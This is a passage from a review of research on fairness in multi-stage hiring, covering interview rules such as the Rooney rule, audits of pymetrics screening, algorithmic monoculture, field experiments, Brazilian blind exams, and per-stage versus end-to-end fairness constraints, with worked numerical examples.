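Suppose again that there are 700 men and 300 women, with two finalists and δ = 1, and that the committee is so biased that it ranks every man above every woman. Without the rule, it picks the two best men, and the second-best has on average half the potential of the best. The best woman has on average √(300/700), or 0.65, times the best man's potential. The rule replaces the second man with her, which raises the finalists' total potential by about 10% on average. She is better than him only 51% of the time, but when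 she is, the difference can be very large.

Milder bias can reverse this result. If a committee that is only slightly biased passes over a woman, the man it preferred is probably better. By Kleinberg and Raghavan's formula, the rule raises quality in this example only if β is above about 3.5, meaning the committee rates a woman's potential at less than a third of its true value. With equal numbers of men and women, β only needs to be above about 1.9. If fewer than one woman applied for every four men, the rule would lower average quality however biased the committee was.

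These thresholds apply to a shortlist of two. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that if the rule raises quality for a short list, it also does so for a slightly longer one. The rule is more likely to raise quality if potential has an upper limit, because the best candidates in both groups are then close to that limit and differ little in potential.

### Why the models disagree

The models differ in what is wrong with the first stage and in where the process ends.

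| Model | Problem at the first stage | Last stage modelled | Effect of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kleinberg and Raghavan | Bias against the minority | Shortlist | More minority finalists, and better finalists if the bias is strong enough |
| Parasurama and Ipeirotis | Fewer women apply | Hiring | More women hired, unless the screen and manager agree completely |
| Farajollahzadeh and colleagues | Scores less informative about one group | Hiring | Slightly more hires from that group, or no change, but possible losses at other firms |

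The rule can improve quality in Kleinberg and Raghavan's model because it corrects the committee's mistakes. The employer in Farajollahzadeh and colleagues' model has already chosen the best set of interviewees, so a rule that forces it to change that set can only reduce the total value of its hires. Kleinberg and Raghavan's model ends at the shortlist, so their result doesn't show whether the minority finalist gets the job.

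We can combine these ideas in the example of 700 men and 300 women. Suppose the screen's scores and the manager's scores have a correlation of 0.5, and either the screen or the manager may lower every woman's score by half a standard deviation.

| Who marks women down | Women hired from an ordinary shortlist of 100 | Women hired from a balanced shortlist |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 3.0 | 4.1 |
| The screen | 2.0 | 4.1 |
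| The manager | 1.3 | 2.0 |
| Both | 0.8 | 2.0 |

The balanced shortlist removes the effect of the screen's bias, because marking all women down equally doesn't change how they rank against each other, but it doesn't correct the manager's bias. If the screen undervalued only some women, such as those with career breaks, the balanced shortlist would still leave them out.

The case for the rule is therefore strongest when there is good evidence that the screen is biased and the manager is not. *Fair Funnels* (2026), by Kim, Long and Tong, models hiring where the minority faces both bias and less accurate evaluation. According to Farajollahzadeh and colleagues' summary, it finds that interventions at the first stage are more effective than those at the second. Employers in the model pay a fixed cost for each person they interview or hire and have no limit on numbers, so more interviews for one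 group needn't take places from the other, and the hiring bar doesn't move.

All of these models cover a single round of hiring, but a rule about interviews may also change later rounds. Celis, Hays and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of the Rooney Rule on Implicit Bias in the Long Term*, model a panel whose bias changes with its selections. In their model, the rule reduces bias much faster when candidates far outnumber the places on the shortlist. In an accompanying experiment, people subject to the rule chose more minority candidates than it required, with little loss of quality. Komiyama and Noda see another benefit, which is that a required interview gives an employer with little data on a minority group more information about one of its members, without a subsidy or a hiring quota.

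## What do records of real hiring pipelines show?

Records of real hiring show racial gaps at the screening stage that a vendor's overall figures can hide, and field experiments show further gaps between the interview and the offer. The largest set of records covers only screening. The technology companies' data in the previous section extend to the offer but include only decisions, not scores, so most evidence about the later stages comes from experiments with trained actors and from Brazilian government hiring.

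### Adverse impact at individual positions

Bommasani and colleagues studied pymetrics records of 4.2 million applications from about 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions. Most of the employers were large companies, and many of the jobs were white-collar, though about an eighth of the applications were for warehouse and other manual work. The vendor could ask the researchers to remove confidential information but could not veto their findings.

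Across all positions combined, the impact ratio was 0.90 for Black applicants, 0.91 for Asian applicants and 0.97 for Hispanic applicants, so none of these groups' ratios would fail the four-fifths rule. But when the researchers tested each position separately, they found adverse impact at 82 of the 772 positions with enough Black applicants to test.

| Group | Positions with adverse impact | Share of the group's applications that went to them | Share of the group's applicants who applied to at least one |
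|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 10.62% | 25.87% | 30.70% |
| Asian | 5.32% | 14.74% | 18.53% |
| Hispanic | 0.80% | 1.56% | 2.03% |
| White | 0.46% | 0.82% | 1.09% |

The last two columns are easy to confuse. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), the researchers' own plain-language summary, gives 26% as a share of Black applicants, but the figure is based on applications.

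If Black and Asian applicants to these positions had been recommended at the same rate as the most-selected group, another 11,513 applications from Black applicants and 29,320 from Asian applicants would have passed. Those 11,513 applications are about 7% of all applications from Black applicants.

#### How pooling hides a gap

Pooling can hide a gap even if no position favours the disadvantaged group. Suppose a vendor screens for two jobs:

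| | White applicants recommended | Black applicants recommended | Black rate divided by white rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance job | 250 of 500 (50%) | 35 of 100 (35%) | 0.70 |
| Warehouse job | 70 of 100 (70%) | 210 of 300 (70%) | 1.00 |
| Both combined | 320 of 600 (53%) | 245 of 400 (61%) | 1.15 |

The finance job shows adverse impact, with a z statistic of about 2.7, while the warehouse job shows equal treatment of the groups. Combining the two jobs' figures makes Black applicants look better off, because most of them applied for the job with the higher recommendation rate.

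Bommasani and colleagues found that averaging impact ratios within an occupation also hid adverse impact at individual positions, except in architecture and engineering, where the average ratio was 0.65 for Black applicants and 0.79 for Asian applicants. Only a few positions in that field had enough applicants to test. In computing and mathematics, 16.7% of positions showed adverse impact against Black applicants, compared with 3.1% in sales.

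Gender gaps were much rarer, with adverse impact against women at 1.75% of positions and against men at 0.10%. But when the researchers compared combinations of race and gender, 43.84% of Black women's applications went to positions with adverse impact against Black women. An audit that tested race and gender separately could miss some of this adverse impact.

#### How firm these numbers are

Testing hundreds of positions will produce some significant gaps by chance. Before correcting for this, Bommasani and colleagues counted 136 positions with adverse impact against Black applicants, or 17.6%. The 82 in the table remain after a correction designed to keep false alarms to about 5% of flagged positions.

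The significance test also tends to flag positions with many applicants, which may be one reason 10.62% of positions account for 25.87% of applications from Black applicants.

Missing data are a bigger concern, since most applicants didn't report their race. Bommasani and colleagues left out those applicants, along with every position where fewer than 30 people in a group reported their race, so they expect their results to understate the total. They are probably right about the number of people affected, but the percentages could be too high or too low if people who report their race differ from those who don't.

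The records also lack any measure of how well applicants would have done the job. Adverse impact can justify an investigation without such a measure, but it doesn't show that the screen predicted performance poorly or that a fairer screen was available.

### Why earlier audits found no problem

Researchers at pymetrics, the vendor, had already studied its results in *AI for Hiring in Context* (Kassir, Baker and colleagues, 2023) and found no group differences that would prompt scrutiny under US employment law. They reported only totals across all applications, and Bommasani and colleagues got the same result when they pooled the data. New York City's guidance on bias audits appears to allow this kind of pooling.

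*Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (2021), by Christo Wilson, Avijit Ghosh and colleagues, reports an audit, conducted with outside researchers, of seven models from the vendor pymetrics. The audit confirmed that pymetrics had constrained the models during training to avoid adverse impact. Pymetrics funded the study, and Lewis Baker and Frida Polli, who co-wrote the paper, also worked on the vendor's own analysis.

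Both findings can be true. The seven models may not have been typical, and a model that meets a fairness constraint on its training data can still fail to meet it for applicants, who may be a very different group.

Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, told the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) that she had expected the vendor's algorithms to be an example of best practice. Marketplace could not reach the company for comment (*AI hiring tools can be biased, new study finds*).

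### Rejection from every position

Systemic rejection means being turned down for every position one applies to. In the pymetrics data, this means the models recommended the applicant for none of those positions. That happened to 10% of people who applied to four positions and 4% of those who applied to ten.

Some people will be this unlucky even if the decisions have nothing to do with each other. Bommasani and colleagues therefore compared the observed rate with an independence baseline. If an applicant applies to k positions with selection rates s₁ to s_k, the baseline chance of rejection from all of them is

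(1 − s₁) × (1 − s₂) × … × (1 − s_k).

If three positions have recommendation rates of 60%, 50% and 40%, and the decisions are independent, an applicant's chance of being recommended for none of them is 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 12%. The researchers averaged this chance over the positions people applied to.

The observed rate exceeded the baseline for every number of applications. As a rough comparison, if every position rejected 41.8% of applicants, the average in the data, about 3% of people who applied to four positions would be rejected from all four. The observed figure was 10%. There is less data on people who applied more often. About 84% of applicants applied only once, and 522 applied exactly ten times, so the 4% represents about 21 people.

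One reason for the repeated rejections is that employers sometimes shared a model. The researchers found 42 models that more than one company used, and the same model gives an applicant the same score each time. But few people applied to two employers with the same model, so this explains little of the excess. A more common reason is that different models used the same gameplay. Twelve of the games were the same for every position, and the vendor reused an applicant's results for 330 days, so playing badly once could affect every application someone made in that time.

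#### The comparison with other employers

To see whether the pattern also occurs without a shared vendor, Bommasani and colleagues used data from *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022). For that experiment, Kline, Rose and Walters sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies between October 2019 and April 2021. Bommasani and colleagues treated résumés with the same name and other key characteristics as coming from one applicant, and counted how often such an applicant received no callbacks.

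| Number of applications | Expected share with no callbacks | Observed share |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 33.3% | 28.9% |
| 10 | 6.4% | 3.2% |
| 15 | 1.6% | 1.9% |
| 20 | 0.4% | 0.5% |

The observed rates were close to the baseline, and the overall difference was not statistically significant. Applicants were more likely to have all four applications rejected than to be rejected everywhere in the pymetrics data, but only because callbacks are rarer than recommendations. Employers called back about a quarter of applicants.

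Bommasani and colleagues suggest that the excess rejections may be a distinctive feature of centralized screening. The comparison is weaker evidence for this than it appears, because Kline and colleagues designed their fictitious résumés to be about equally appealing. Real applicants differ in strength, and a weak one may be rejected by every employer even if each decides alone.

Suppose each employer uses its own screen, and the screens make independent errors. Half of all applicants pass any given screen 83% of the time, and the other half pass 33% of the time. The average pass rate is then 58%, as in the pymetrics data. After four applications, about 10% of applicants have no recommendation, since (0.17⁴ + 0.67⁴)/2 ≈ 0.10. This matches the observed rate, even though the employers in this example share no algorithm.

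With the pymetrics data, we can't tell real differences in suitability from one vendor's repeated mistakes. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that the lack of information on applicant quality affects this finding. A better comparison would follow the same real applicants through several vendors' screens.

#### Would applying more widely help?

Algorithms make it possible to test what would have happened if someone had applied elsewhere. The researchers sampled 1,000 applicants and had the vendor score them with 495 models, which produced usable results for 939 people. Each of these people got recommendations from at least 52 models, or about 11%.

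Nobody applies to every job, so Bommasani and colleagues also tried a more realistic version:

1. They listed the models that had screened each person.
2. They added every model that had at least one applicant in common with those on the list. This raised the average number of models per person from 1.23 to 145.
3. They drew a fixed number of models at random from each person's longer list.
4. They counted the people whom none of the drawn models recommended.

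The share of people with no recommendation fell below 0.1% only with 25 models, whereas 10 would have been enough if the models' decisions were independent. The exact figure of 25 is uncertain because 0.1% of 939 people is about one person. Submitting 25 applications also doesn't guarantee an interview, since a recommendation only puts someone in the pool that recruiters consider.

### Does a shared screen leave people worse off?

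Bommasani and colleagues use the term "algorithmic monoculture" for a situation in which many employers rely on the same or similar algorithms. Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that such a monoculture is less harmful than its critics suppose.

They point out that a shared algorithm doesn't change the number of jobs. If 100 people compete for 90 jobs, ten will be left without one whether the employers use one algorithm or ninety. An applicant rejected by one employer may also be the next employer's first choice, because the first employer's favourite has already been hired.

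A shared algorithm also isn't necessarily more likely to exclude a particular person. Suppose two employers each hire one of three candidates, and every ranking is equally likely. If the employers share one ranking, a candidate misses out only by coming last, which has a one in three chance. If they use separate rankings, a candidate can miss out in more ways, for instance by coming second in both when the employers have different favourites, but the chance is still one in three.

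The same is true of groups. If every available algorithm ranked some group at the bottom, using only one would certainly exclude a group, while using several might not. If no algorithm were that biased, no single one could exclude a whole group, but several together still could.

These arguments are convincing reasons to reject the idea that a shared screen must increase unemployment, but weaker reasons to dismiss the concern that the same people may suffer from the same mistake repeatedly. Hedden and Raghavan reply that separate algorithms can also exclude the same person repeatedly. If one employer ranks candidates A, B, C and another ranks them C, B, A, then B gets neither job, and still gets neither if both rankings reverse the next year. This example shows that repeated exclusion is possible with shared or separate algorithms, but not that it is equally common with both in practice.

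#### Screening and hiring

Hedden and Raghavan mostly consider employers that use an algorithm to rank all applicants and hire from the top. They doubt that passing a screen is worth much to someone who doesn't get the job. They say that a sports team that misses the playoffs still had a chance to win the championship when the season began.

In a pipeline, however, the value of passing a screen depends on how accurate the next stage is. Suppose every screen wrongly rejects 30% of suitable applicants and wrongly passes 30% of unsuitable ones. If five employers share a screen, 30% of suitable applicants fail at all five. If they use five independent screens, about 0.2% do, but 83% of unsuitable applicants pass at least one. An accurate interview can remove the unsuitable applicants at some cost, but it can't recover suitable ones who never reached it. Independent screens are therefore more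 attractive when the later stages are accurate.

Hedden and Raghavan accept that several independent algorithms, each as accurate as a shared one, can together make better choices because their errors differ. They note that combining all the algorithms into one could do as well or better, though it is unclear whether competing employers could do this.

They are less worried about whether applicants can improve. A strict system that sends one set of scores to every employer would prevent people from learning from a rejection, but they regard a system that judges people only on things they can't change as a caricature. The pymetrics process comes fairly close to such a system for 330 days at a time, so this objection is stronger there than in their general discussion.

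Bias can be easier to find when employers share a vendor. Bommasani and colleagues could compare 156 employers only because one company held all the data.

### From interview to job offer

Researchers have measured discrimination after the screen by sending pairs of trained actors to apply for the same jobs. The actors in each pair have equivalent qualifications but belong to different racial or ethnic groups, and they attend interviews if invited. This is expensive, so most field experiments stop at the callback.

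*Evidence from Field Experiments in Hiring Shows Substantial Additional Racial Discrimination* combines 12 studies that followed applicants through to the job offer, with more than 13,000 applications in total. Majority applicants received 53% more callbacks and 145% more job offers than comparable minority applicants. The impact ratios for minority applicants are therefore about 0.65 at the callback and 0.41 at the offer. Dividing the second by the first gives about 0.62 for the last stage, so roughly half the overall disparity arises after the callback.

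In an earlier draft, *Meta-Analysis of Field Experiments Shows Significantly More Racial Discrimination in Job Offers*, Quillian, Lee and Oliver (2018) estimated that among applicants who reached the interview, majority applicants received about 46% more offers than minority applicants, an impact ratio of 0.69. The overall gap was larger at the offer than at the callback in 13 of the 15 comparisons between a minority and the majority.

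Discrimination continued after the callback, although there were good reasons to expect less of it at that stage. Employers who strongly discriminate should reject minority applicants early, leaving fairer employers to hold the interviews. An interview also provides information about the individual, which should reduce statistical discrimination. But Quillian and colleagues note that race is more obvious in person than from a name, and that the interviewer may not be the person who chose the shortlist. Discrimination before the callback was only weakly related to discrimination after it, with a correlation of 0.21 in the published version, so an employer with a fair screen may still have unfair interviews.

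#### Choosing the right denominator

An earlier review concluded that discrimination declines from stage to stage. Quillian and colleagues attribute that conclusion to the review's choice of denominator, and illustrate this with an invented example. Suppose 100 pairs of applicants, each with one majority and one minority member, ask about a job. Employers encourage only the majority applicant in 20 pairs, only the minority applicant in 5, and both in 40. The net gap is 20 minus 5, or 15% of all pairs.

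The 40 pairs then apply, and in 10 of them only the majority applicant gets an interview. That is 10% of the original 100, so discrimination seems to fall, but it is 25% of the 40 pairs that could face discrimination at this stage.

#### Limits of the experiments

There are only twelve studies, and their results vary widely. In the draft, the 95% confidence interval for the overall advantage in offers ran from 59% to 224%. Some studies sent actors to interviews only if both members of a pair were invited, so the researchers had to estimate what would have happened to the other pairs. Actors also know which group they represent, which could affect how they behave.

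The callback gaps in these studies were close to those in 65 callback-only studies from the same countries, which suggests that the jobs and employers weren't unusual. But several of these studies date from the 1990s and 2000s, so they provide little evidence about interviews that follow an algorithmic screen.

### Selection for government jobs in Brazil

Brazil's public sector provides scores from real selection processes. Under its system of competitive examinations, the job announcement fixes the stages and their weights, and jobs go to the candidates with the highest combined scores. Evaluators can't skip a stage or overrule the result, so any bias has to enter through the scores.

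Mocanu (2024), in *Designing Gender Equity*, took these scores from government gazettes. She studied a requirement in the 1988 constitution that hiring be impartial. Federal employers could no longer rely only on interviews, oral exams or practical tests, and had to make their written exams blind by hiding candidates' names from markers. State governments introduced the change later, so Mocanu compared women's and men's results for the same occupations in federal and state hiring from 1986 to 1990.

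| Outcome in federal hiring | Change in women's results relative to men's |
|---|---|
| Written exam scores | up 0.13 standard deviations |
| Interview, oral and practical scores | no significant change |
| Final scores | up 0.14 standard deviations |
| Chance of being hired | gap reduced by 0.7 percentage points, or 44% |

The change in final scores closed the score gap between men and women. The hiring gap narrowed but didn't close, because a higher score helps only if it moves someone above the cutoff for a job. Evaluators did not respond to blind exams by marking women down at the interview, so the bias removed at one stage did not move to another.

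Women's share of applicants also rose by about one percentage point. To check whether stronger female applicants explained the results, Mocanu followed people who applied more than once. Their scores changed by at least as much, so the improvement did not come from stronger female applicants.

#### Which change made the difference

Hiring stages changed differently across occupations, depending on what each had used before. An earlier version of Mocanu's paper gives some of the initial gaps in percentage points.

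| Stages before the reform | Stages after it | Effect on the gender gap in hiring |
|---|---|---|
| Written exam | Blind written exam | 1.5-point gap reduced by about a third |
| Interview or other non-written test | The same test plus a blind exam | 17-point gap reduced by about 35% |
| Interview or other non-written test | Blind exam only | 17-point gap reduced by about 41% |
| Written exam and non-written test | Both, with the written exam blind | No change on average |
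| Written exam and non-written test | Blind exam only | No change |

The 17-point gap in occupations where employers used only non-written tests can't all be attributed to those tests, because these occupations may have differed in other ways. The reductions are better evidence because they come from comparing the same occupations before and after the reform.

When employers kept both stages, the blind exam narrowed the gap only if it counted for enough of the final score. Combining scores this way differs from a filtering pipeline, where a candidate who fails one stage can't make up for it at another.

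The last row is harder to explain. Mocanu suggests that interviews give evaluators useful information as well as room for bias, and that without this information they rely more on their beliefs about women. But the people marking a blind exam don't know which candidates are women, and the scores determine the ranking. The exam itself may instead have put some able women at a disadvantage. Either way, removing the stage that gives evaluators the most discretion did not reliably help women.

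More recent Brazilian records support the link between discretion and bias. In the earlier version, Mocanu reports that women and men received the same average scores on résumés and blind exams, but women scored about four percentage points lower on non-written tests. She compared each woman's scores across committees and found that this penalty was smaller where more members were women. Most of the improvement came from male evaluators, who gave women higher marks when more of their fellow evaluators were women.

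Government hiring has stricter rules than most private hiring, so a manager at a private company who can ignore test scores might undo the effect of a blind exam. The study is also about gender, while the actor experiments are about race and ethnicity.

### Screening by language models

The pymetrics models scored games, and the records end before employers widely used large language models. Newer studies test language models on résumés, but few measure more than one stage. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (2026), a review of AI in hiring, finds that researchers study screening most. It also warns that combining tools from several vendors makes the source of a bias hard to isolate.

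The largest of these tests copies the design of Kline, Rose and Walters. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave each of 14 language models pairs of résumés for 24,024 job postings and asked whether to advance each candidate to a phone screen. Racial bias reversed direction between older and newer models. An employer that updates its model could reverse the bias of its screen without changing anything else, and an audit of the old model would no longer apply. The study ends at the phone screen, so it can't show whether later stages would reduce or increase the gap.

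Other work has the same limit. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025) uses real résumés to compare several language models with a commercial hiring model on both accuracy and impact ratios. It tests how well the models match people to jobs, not who gets hired. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) describes a five-stage pipeline, but the stages are steps in its audit, such as generating artificial résumés and ranking them.

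The studies that cover two decisions are simulations or laboratory experiments. *Beyond Outcome Gaps* simulates hiring committees and records a gap at each of two stages, while Wilson, Sim and colleagues tested how people respond to a model's recommendations. None of these studies follows real applicants from screening by a language model through interviews to a job offer.

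## At which stage should fairness be required, and what does it cost?

An employer that has to be fair only in its final hires can often choose better people, sometimes much better, than one that has to be fair at every stage, because it can use its interviews where they reveal the most. But requiring fairness only in the final hires allows very unequal treatment at earlier stages.

In the simplest case, the choice of stage makes no difference. In Bower and colleagues' example of minority interviewees, the stage at which the company applied a preference affected neither the average number of minority hires nor the variance. The stage matters when the screen and the interview reveal different things about candidates and the employer can interview only a limited number of them.

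A third option is to design an early stage to suit the later ones, as robust cohort selection and the complementary shortlist algorithm do. *Uncertainty Quantification for Fairness in Two-Stage Recommender Systems* (2022) applies this idea to systems that first pick a set of candidates and then rank them, including those used in hiring. The first stage has to let through enough suitable candidates from each group.

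### Every stage or only the last

Emelianov and colleagues call per-stage fairness local and end-to-end fairness global. Under the conditions given earlier, local fairness guarantees global fairness, so the best selection under global fairness is at least as good as the best under local fairness.

An invented example shows how they can differ. Suppose 100 people from each group apply for 20 jobs, and 20 people in each group are qualified. In group A, all the qualified people hold a certificate and nobody else does. In group B, nobody holds one because their colleges don't offer it. The employer sees who has a certificate at the screening stage, and can then interview up to 60 people to find out who is qualified. With no fairness requirement, it would interview the 20 certificate holders and hire them all.

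Under per-stage demographic parity, the employer interviews 30 people from each group and hires ten from each. It easily finds ten qualified people in A. But the 30 interviewees from B include only six qualified people on average, so the other four jobs for B go to unqualified people.

Under end-to-end parity, the employer can interview ten certificate holders from A and 50 people from B. On average, ten of the 50 are qualified, so all 20 hires are qualified.

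The second policy gives qualified people in both groups a 50% chance of a job, while the first gives them a 50% chance in A and 30% in B. The second also meets equal opportunity at each stage, since half of the qualified people in each group get an interview and all of those qualified people then get a job. It looks worse at the screen if judged by overall pass rates, which are 10% for A and 50% for B. The choice of fairness measure can therefore matter as much as the choice of stage.

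#### Finding the best selection

To find the best policy under either requirement, Emelianov and colleagues turn the problem into a linear program, a kind of optimization that standard software solves quickly. The obvious unknowns are the chances of passing each stage, but these multiply together, so the problem isn't linear. They instead use q₁(x) and q₂(x), the shares of people with features x who remain after the first and second stages. The employer then maximizes

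(1/α₂) × Σ P(x) × P(qualified | x) × q₂(x),

where α₂ is the share of applicants it hires. This quantity is precision, the share of hires who are qualified. The constraints are:

- The interviews fit the budget: Σ P(x) q₁(x) ≤ α₁.
- The employer fills its jobs: Σ P(x) q₂(x) = α₂.
- Nobody returns after a rejection: q₂(x) ≤ q₁(x).
- The screen uses only the features visible at that stage.
- The groups' rates are equal, either at both stages or only at the end. These conditions are also linear in q₁ and q₂.

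The number of unknowns grows exponentially with the number of features, so this version suits only short lists of features.

Emelianov and colleagues use two measures to compare the two solutions. The price of local fairness is the precision of the best end-to-end fair selection divided by that of the best per-stage fair selection. In the certificate example, it is 20/16, or 1.25. The violation of local fairness is the gap between the groups' pass rates at the screen under the best end-to-end fair selection, which is 0.40 in the example.

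Requiring fairness at every stage can lower precision by a factor of at most 1 divided by the share of applicants who are qualified, because choosing people by lottery is fair at every stage and has a precision equal to that share. The factor also can't exceed 1/α₂, where α₂ is the share of applicants hired. For an employer that hires 30% of applicants, 1/α₂ is about 3.3.

### When the employer learns who belongs to which group

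Emelianov and colleagues calculated both measures on three datasets, covering German borrowers, reoffending among US defendants, and the incomes of 48,842 adults. They reduced each dataset to six yes-or-no features, split these artificially between two stages, and selected 30% of people at the end. They repeated this for every combination of features and a range of shortlist sizes.

The price reached 1.6 in some cases. The paper calls this a 60% reduction in precision, but by its definition the precision under per-stage fairness is 1/1.6, or 62.5%, of the other precision, which is a 37.5% reduction. The violation reached 0.6, as when a screen passes 80% of one group and 20% of the other. These are the extremes of many artificial set-ups, none of which used hiring data, so they show what is possible, not what a typical employer would face.

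Both measures depended on when the decision-maker learned people's group membership. The price was generally higher when this happened at the second stage, and the violation was generally higher when it happened at the first. The certificate example follows the same pattern:

| When the employer sees group membership | Requirement | Interviews, A and B | Qualified people among 20 hires |
|---|---|---|---|
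| At the screen | Per-stage | 30 and 30 | 16 |
| At the screen | End-to-end | 10 and 50 | 20 |
| Only at the interview | Per-stage | 30 and 30 | 12 |
| Only at the interview | End-to-end | 32 and 28 | 15.6 |
| Never | Either | 30 and 30 | 12 |

If the screen has no access to group membership, any preference for certificate holders favours group A. Per-stage parity then forces the employer to ignore certificates and choose interviewees by lottery. Under end-to-end parity, the employer can still interview ten certificate holders, fill the other places by lottery, and balance the groups when it hires. The price rises from 1.25 to about 1.30, while the violation falls from 0.40 to about 0.04.

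Emelianov and colleagues conclude that someone who wants fair early stages can either require them or hide group membership from the screen. But in the example, hiding it lowers the number of qualified hires under end-to-end fairness from 20 to 15.6. In some of their cases, with group membership revealed at the second stage, the price and the violation were both large, so neither requirement was a good substitute for the other.

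### Compared with no fairness requirement

The price of local fairness does not include the cost of end-to-end fairness itself. *Markovian Search with Ex-Ante Constraints* estimates that cost in simulations where an employer interviews 60 candidates one at a time, at a cost, and hires up to 20. Half the candidates belong to a minority whose measured quality is lower than their true quality.

When the measurements understated the minority's quality by 30%, an unconstrained employer hired about ten more people from the majority than from the minority. Requiring equal expected hires from the two groups lowered the measured value of the search by less than 6%, and it made the employer better off in terms of true quality. When the bias was very severe, however, strict parity could leave jobs unfilled, and a lower quota worked better.

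Parity in hiring keeps the order of candidates within each group, because the employer adds the same bonus to everyone's value in one group and subtracts it from everyone's value in the other. Parity in interviews can change the order, because the employer acts as if interviews with one group cost less.

To see why, suppose one candidate is certainly worth 10, and another has a 20% chance of being worth 20 and is otherwise worth nothing. In the best search, the employer interviews candidates from highest to lowest index σ, which solves E[max(v − σ, 0)] = c, where v is the candidate's value and c is the cost of an interview. At a cost of 3, the safe candidate's index is 7 and the risky candidate's is 5, so the employer interviews the safe candidate first. If the employer treats the cost as 2, the indices become 8 and 10, and the employer interviews the risky candidate first.

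#### When parity at the screen improves quality

Requiring fairness at the screening stage can also improve hiring when scores are right on average but noisier for one group. *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance* (Emelianov, Gast and colleagues, 2020) studies an employer that doesn't know how the noise differs and picks the applicants with the highest scores. If it selects fewer than half of the applicants, it takes too many from the group with noisier scores, because more of them get very high scores by luck.

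Suppose two groups are the same size and types in both have mean 0 and variance 1, but the noise in their scores has variance 0.25 in group A and 3 in group B. If the employer selects the top 10% of scores overall, it takes about 4% of A and 16% of B, and the average type of those selected is 0.99. If it selects the top 10% of each group instead, the average rises to 1.22.

The paper proves that demographic parity always raises average quality in such a one-stage selection. With a second stage that reveals true quality, parity at the screen still helps if the shortlist is only slightly longer than the list of hires, or if it is very long. At lengths in between, parity can do harm, but much less than the good it does in the other cases.

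To apply parity, the employer needs to know only who belongs to which group. But the gain from parity depends on the employer not knowing how noisy the scores are. If it knew, it could correct for the noise and might gain nothing from parity. Parity also helps the group with more accurate scores, which may not be the minority.

### Equal opportunity with a fixed set of tests

An employer often can't redesign its tests, especially if it buys them from vendors. Blum and colleagues therefore leave the tests before the final interview unchanged, and achieve equal opportunity by changing only who moves on after each one. Their policy gives people who pass a test one chance of moving on and people who fail it another, and these chances may differ by group.

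A policy can be judged by its precision and recall. Precision here is the share of interviewees who are qualified, so 1/precision is the number of interviews per qualified person found. Recall is the share of qualified applicants who reach the interview. An employer with low recall needs more applicants for each hire.

One test in their paper passes all qualified people in group A but only 80% of those in group B, and it passes half of the unqualified people in each group. Suppose 100 people from each group take it, half of them qualified.

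| Who gets an interview | Qualified interviewees, A and B | Unqualified interviewees, A and B | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone who passes | 50 and 40 | 25 and 25 | 64.3% | 90% |
| 80% of those who pass in A, all who pass in B | 40 and 40 | 20 and 25 | 64.0% | 80% |
| Everyone who passes in A, everyone in B | 50 and 50 | 25 and 50 | 57.1% | 100% |

The second and third policies both satisfy equal opportunity. The second has the higher precision and is an example of what Blum and colleagues call the Opportunity Ratio policy. With several tests, it works as follows:

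1. For each group, multiply together the chances that a qualified person passes each test.
2. Find the group with the lowest product.
3. In every other group, promote only some of those who pass the first test, chosen at random. The share is the lowest product divided by the group's own product.
4. After that, promote everyone who passes and nobody who fails.

Blum and colleagues prove that if every test passes qualified people more often than unqualified ones, no other policy satisfying equal opportunity has higher precision. The policy disadvantages the people in A who passed but lost their interview in a lottery.

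#### The cost of equal opportunity at every test

In this model, requiring equal opportunity at every test can lower recall but doesn't lower precision. Suppose qualified people in group A pass two tests with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, and those in group B with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.9. If the employer follows the test results, 54% of qualified people in each group reach the interview, which satisfies equal opportunity end to end. To satisfy it at each test, the employer has to lower the higher pass rate to 60% both times, so only 36% of qualified people in each group reach the interview. The employer then needs 1.5 times as many applicants for each hire.

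Emelianov and colleagues, by contrast, find that per-stage fairness lowers precision. The employer in their model has to fill a fixed number of jobs from a fixed pool, so it hires weaker candidates. The employer in Blum and colleagues' model has no such limit and can make up the loss by attracting more applicants. The first model is closer to an employer with a few vacancies and a deadline, and the second to one that hires continuously.

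An employer that cares about recall as well as precision may do better by skipping some tests for some groups. In the earlier example of two tests that each work for only one group, giving each group only the test that works for it lets through 75% of qualified people. The Opportunity Ratio policy, which uses both tests on everyone, lets through 37.5% with the same perfect precision. Blum and colleagues show that the best policies follow or skip each test completely for each group, with a lottery at one test at most.

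The employer can't decide which tests to use by looking at each one separately. Suppose half of the applicants are qualified, and the employer gives precision twice the weight of recall. The first test passes half of the qualified people and no unqualified ones. The second and third each pass 99% of the qualified people and half of the unqualified ones. If only the first two tests are available, the best policy is to use the first alone, which scores 0.83. If all three are available, it is better to drop the first and use the other two, which scores 0.86.

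#### Without group membership

These policies treat people with the same test result differently depending on their group, which the law may forbid. To show what an employer can lose under a group-blind rule, Blum and colleagues describe a test that passes all qualified people in group A, half of the qualified people in group B, and no unqualified people. An employer that can use group membership interviews half of those who pass in A and everyone who passes in B, and every interviewee is qualified.

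A group-blind employer has to give everyone who passes the test the same chance of an interview, p, and everyone who fails it the same chance, f. A qualified person's chance of an interview is then p in group A, where all qualified people pass, and (p + f)/2 in group B, where half of them do. These chances are equal only if p equals f, so the employer has to ignore the test, even though it never passes an unqualified person. If 20% of applicants are qualified, the employer then needs five interviews on average to find each qualified person, instead of one.

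### Where a limited budget does the most good

The pipelines discussed so far only select people, but a government or large employer can also pay to improve people's chances, for example through training or internships. In the layered model of Arunachaleswaran and colleagues, a planner divides a budget for such improvements among the layers. Each person starts in one of several positions, and the cost of changing a chance of moving on is proportional to the size of the change.

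Suppose 80% of people start in group A and 20% in group B. The chance of an internship is 60% in A and 20% in B. Half of those with an internship get a good job, compared with 10% of the others. The planner can raise only one of these chances, by 20 percentage points.

| Chance that the planner raises | Good job, A | Good job, B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34% | 18% | 30.8% |
| Internship for A | 42% | 18% | 37.2% |
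| Internship for B | 34% | 26% | 32.4% |
| Job after an internship | 46% | 22% | 41.2% |
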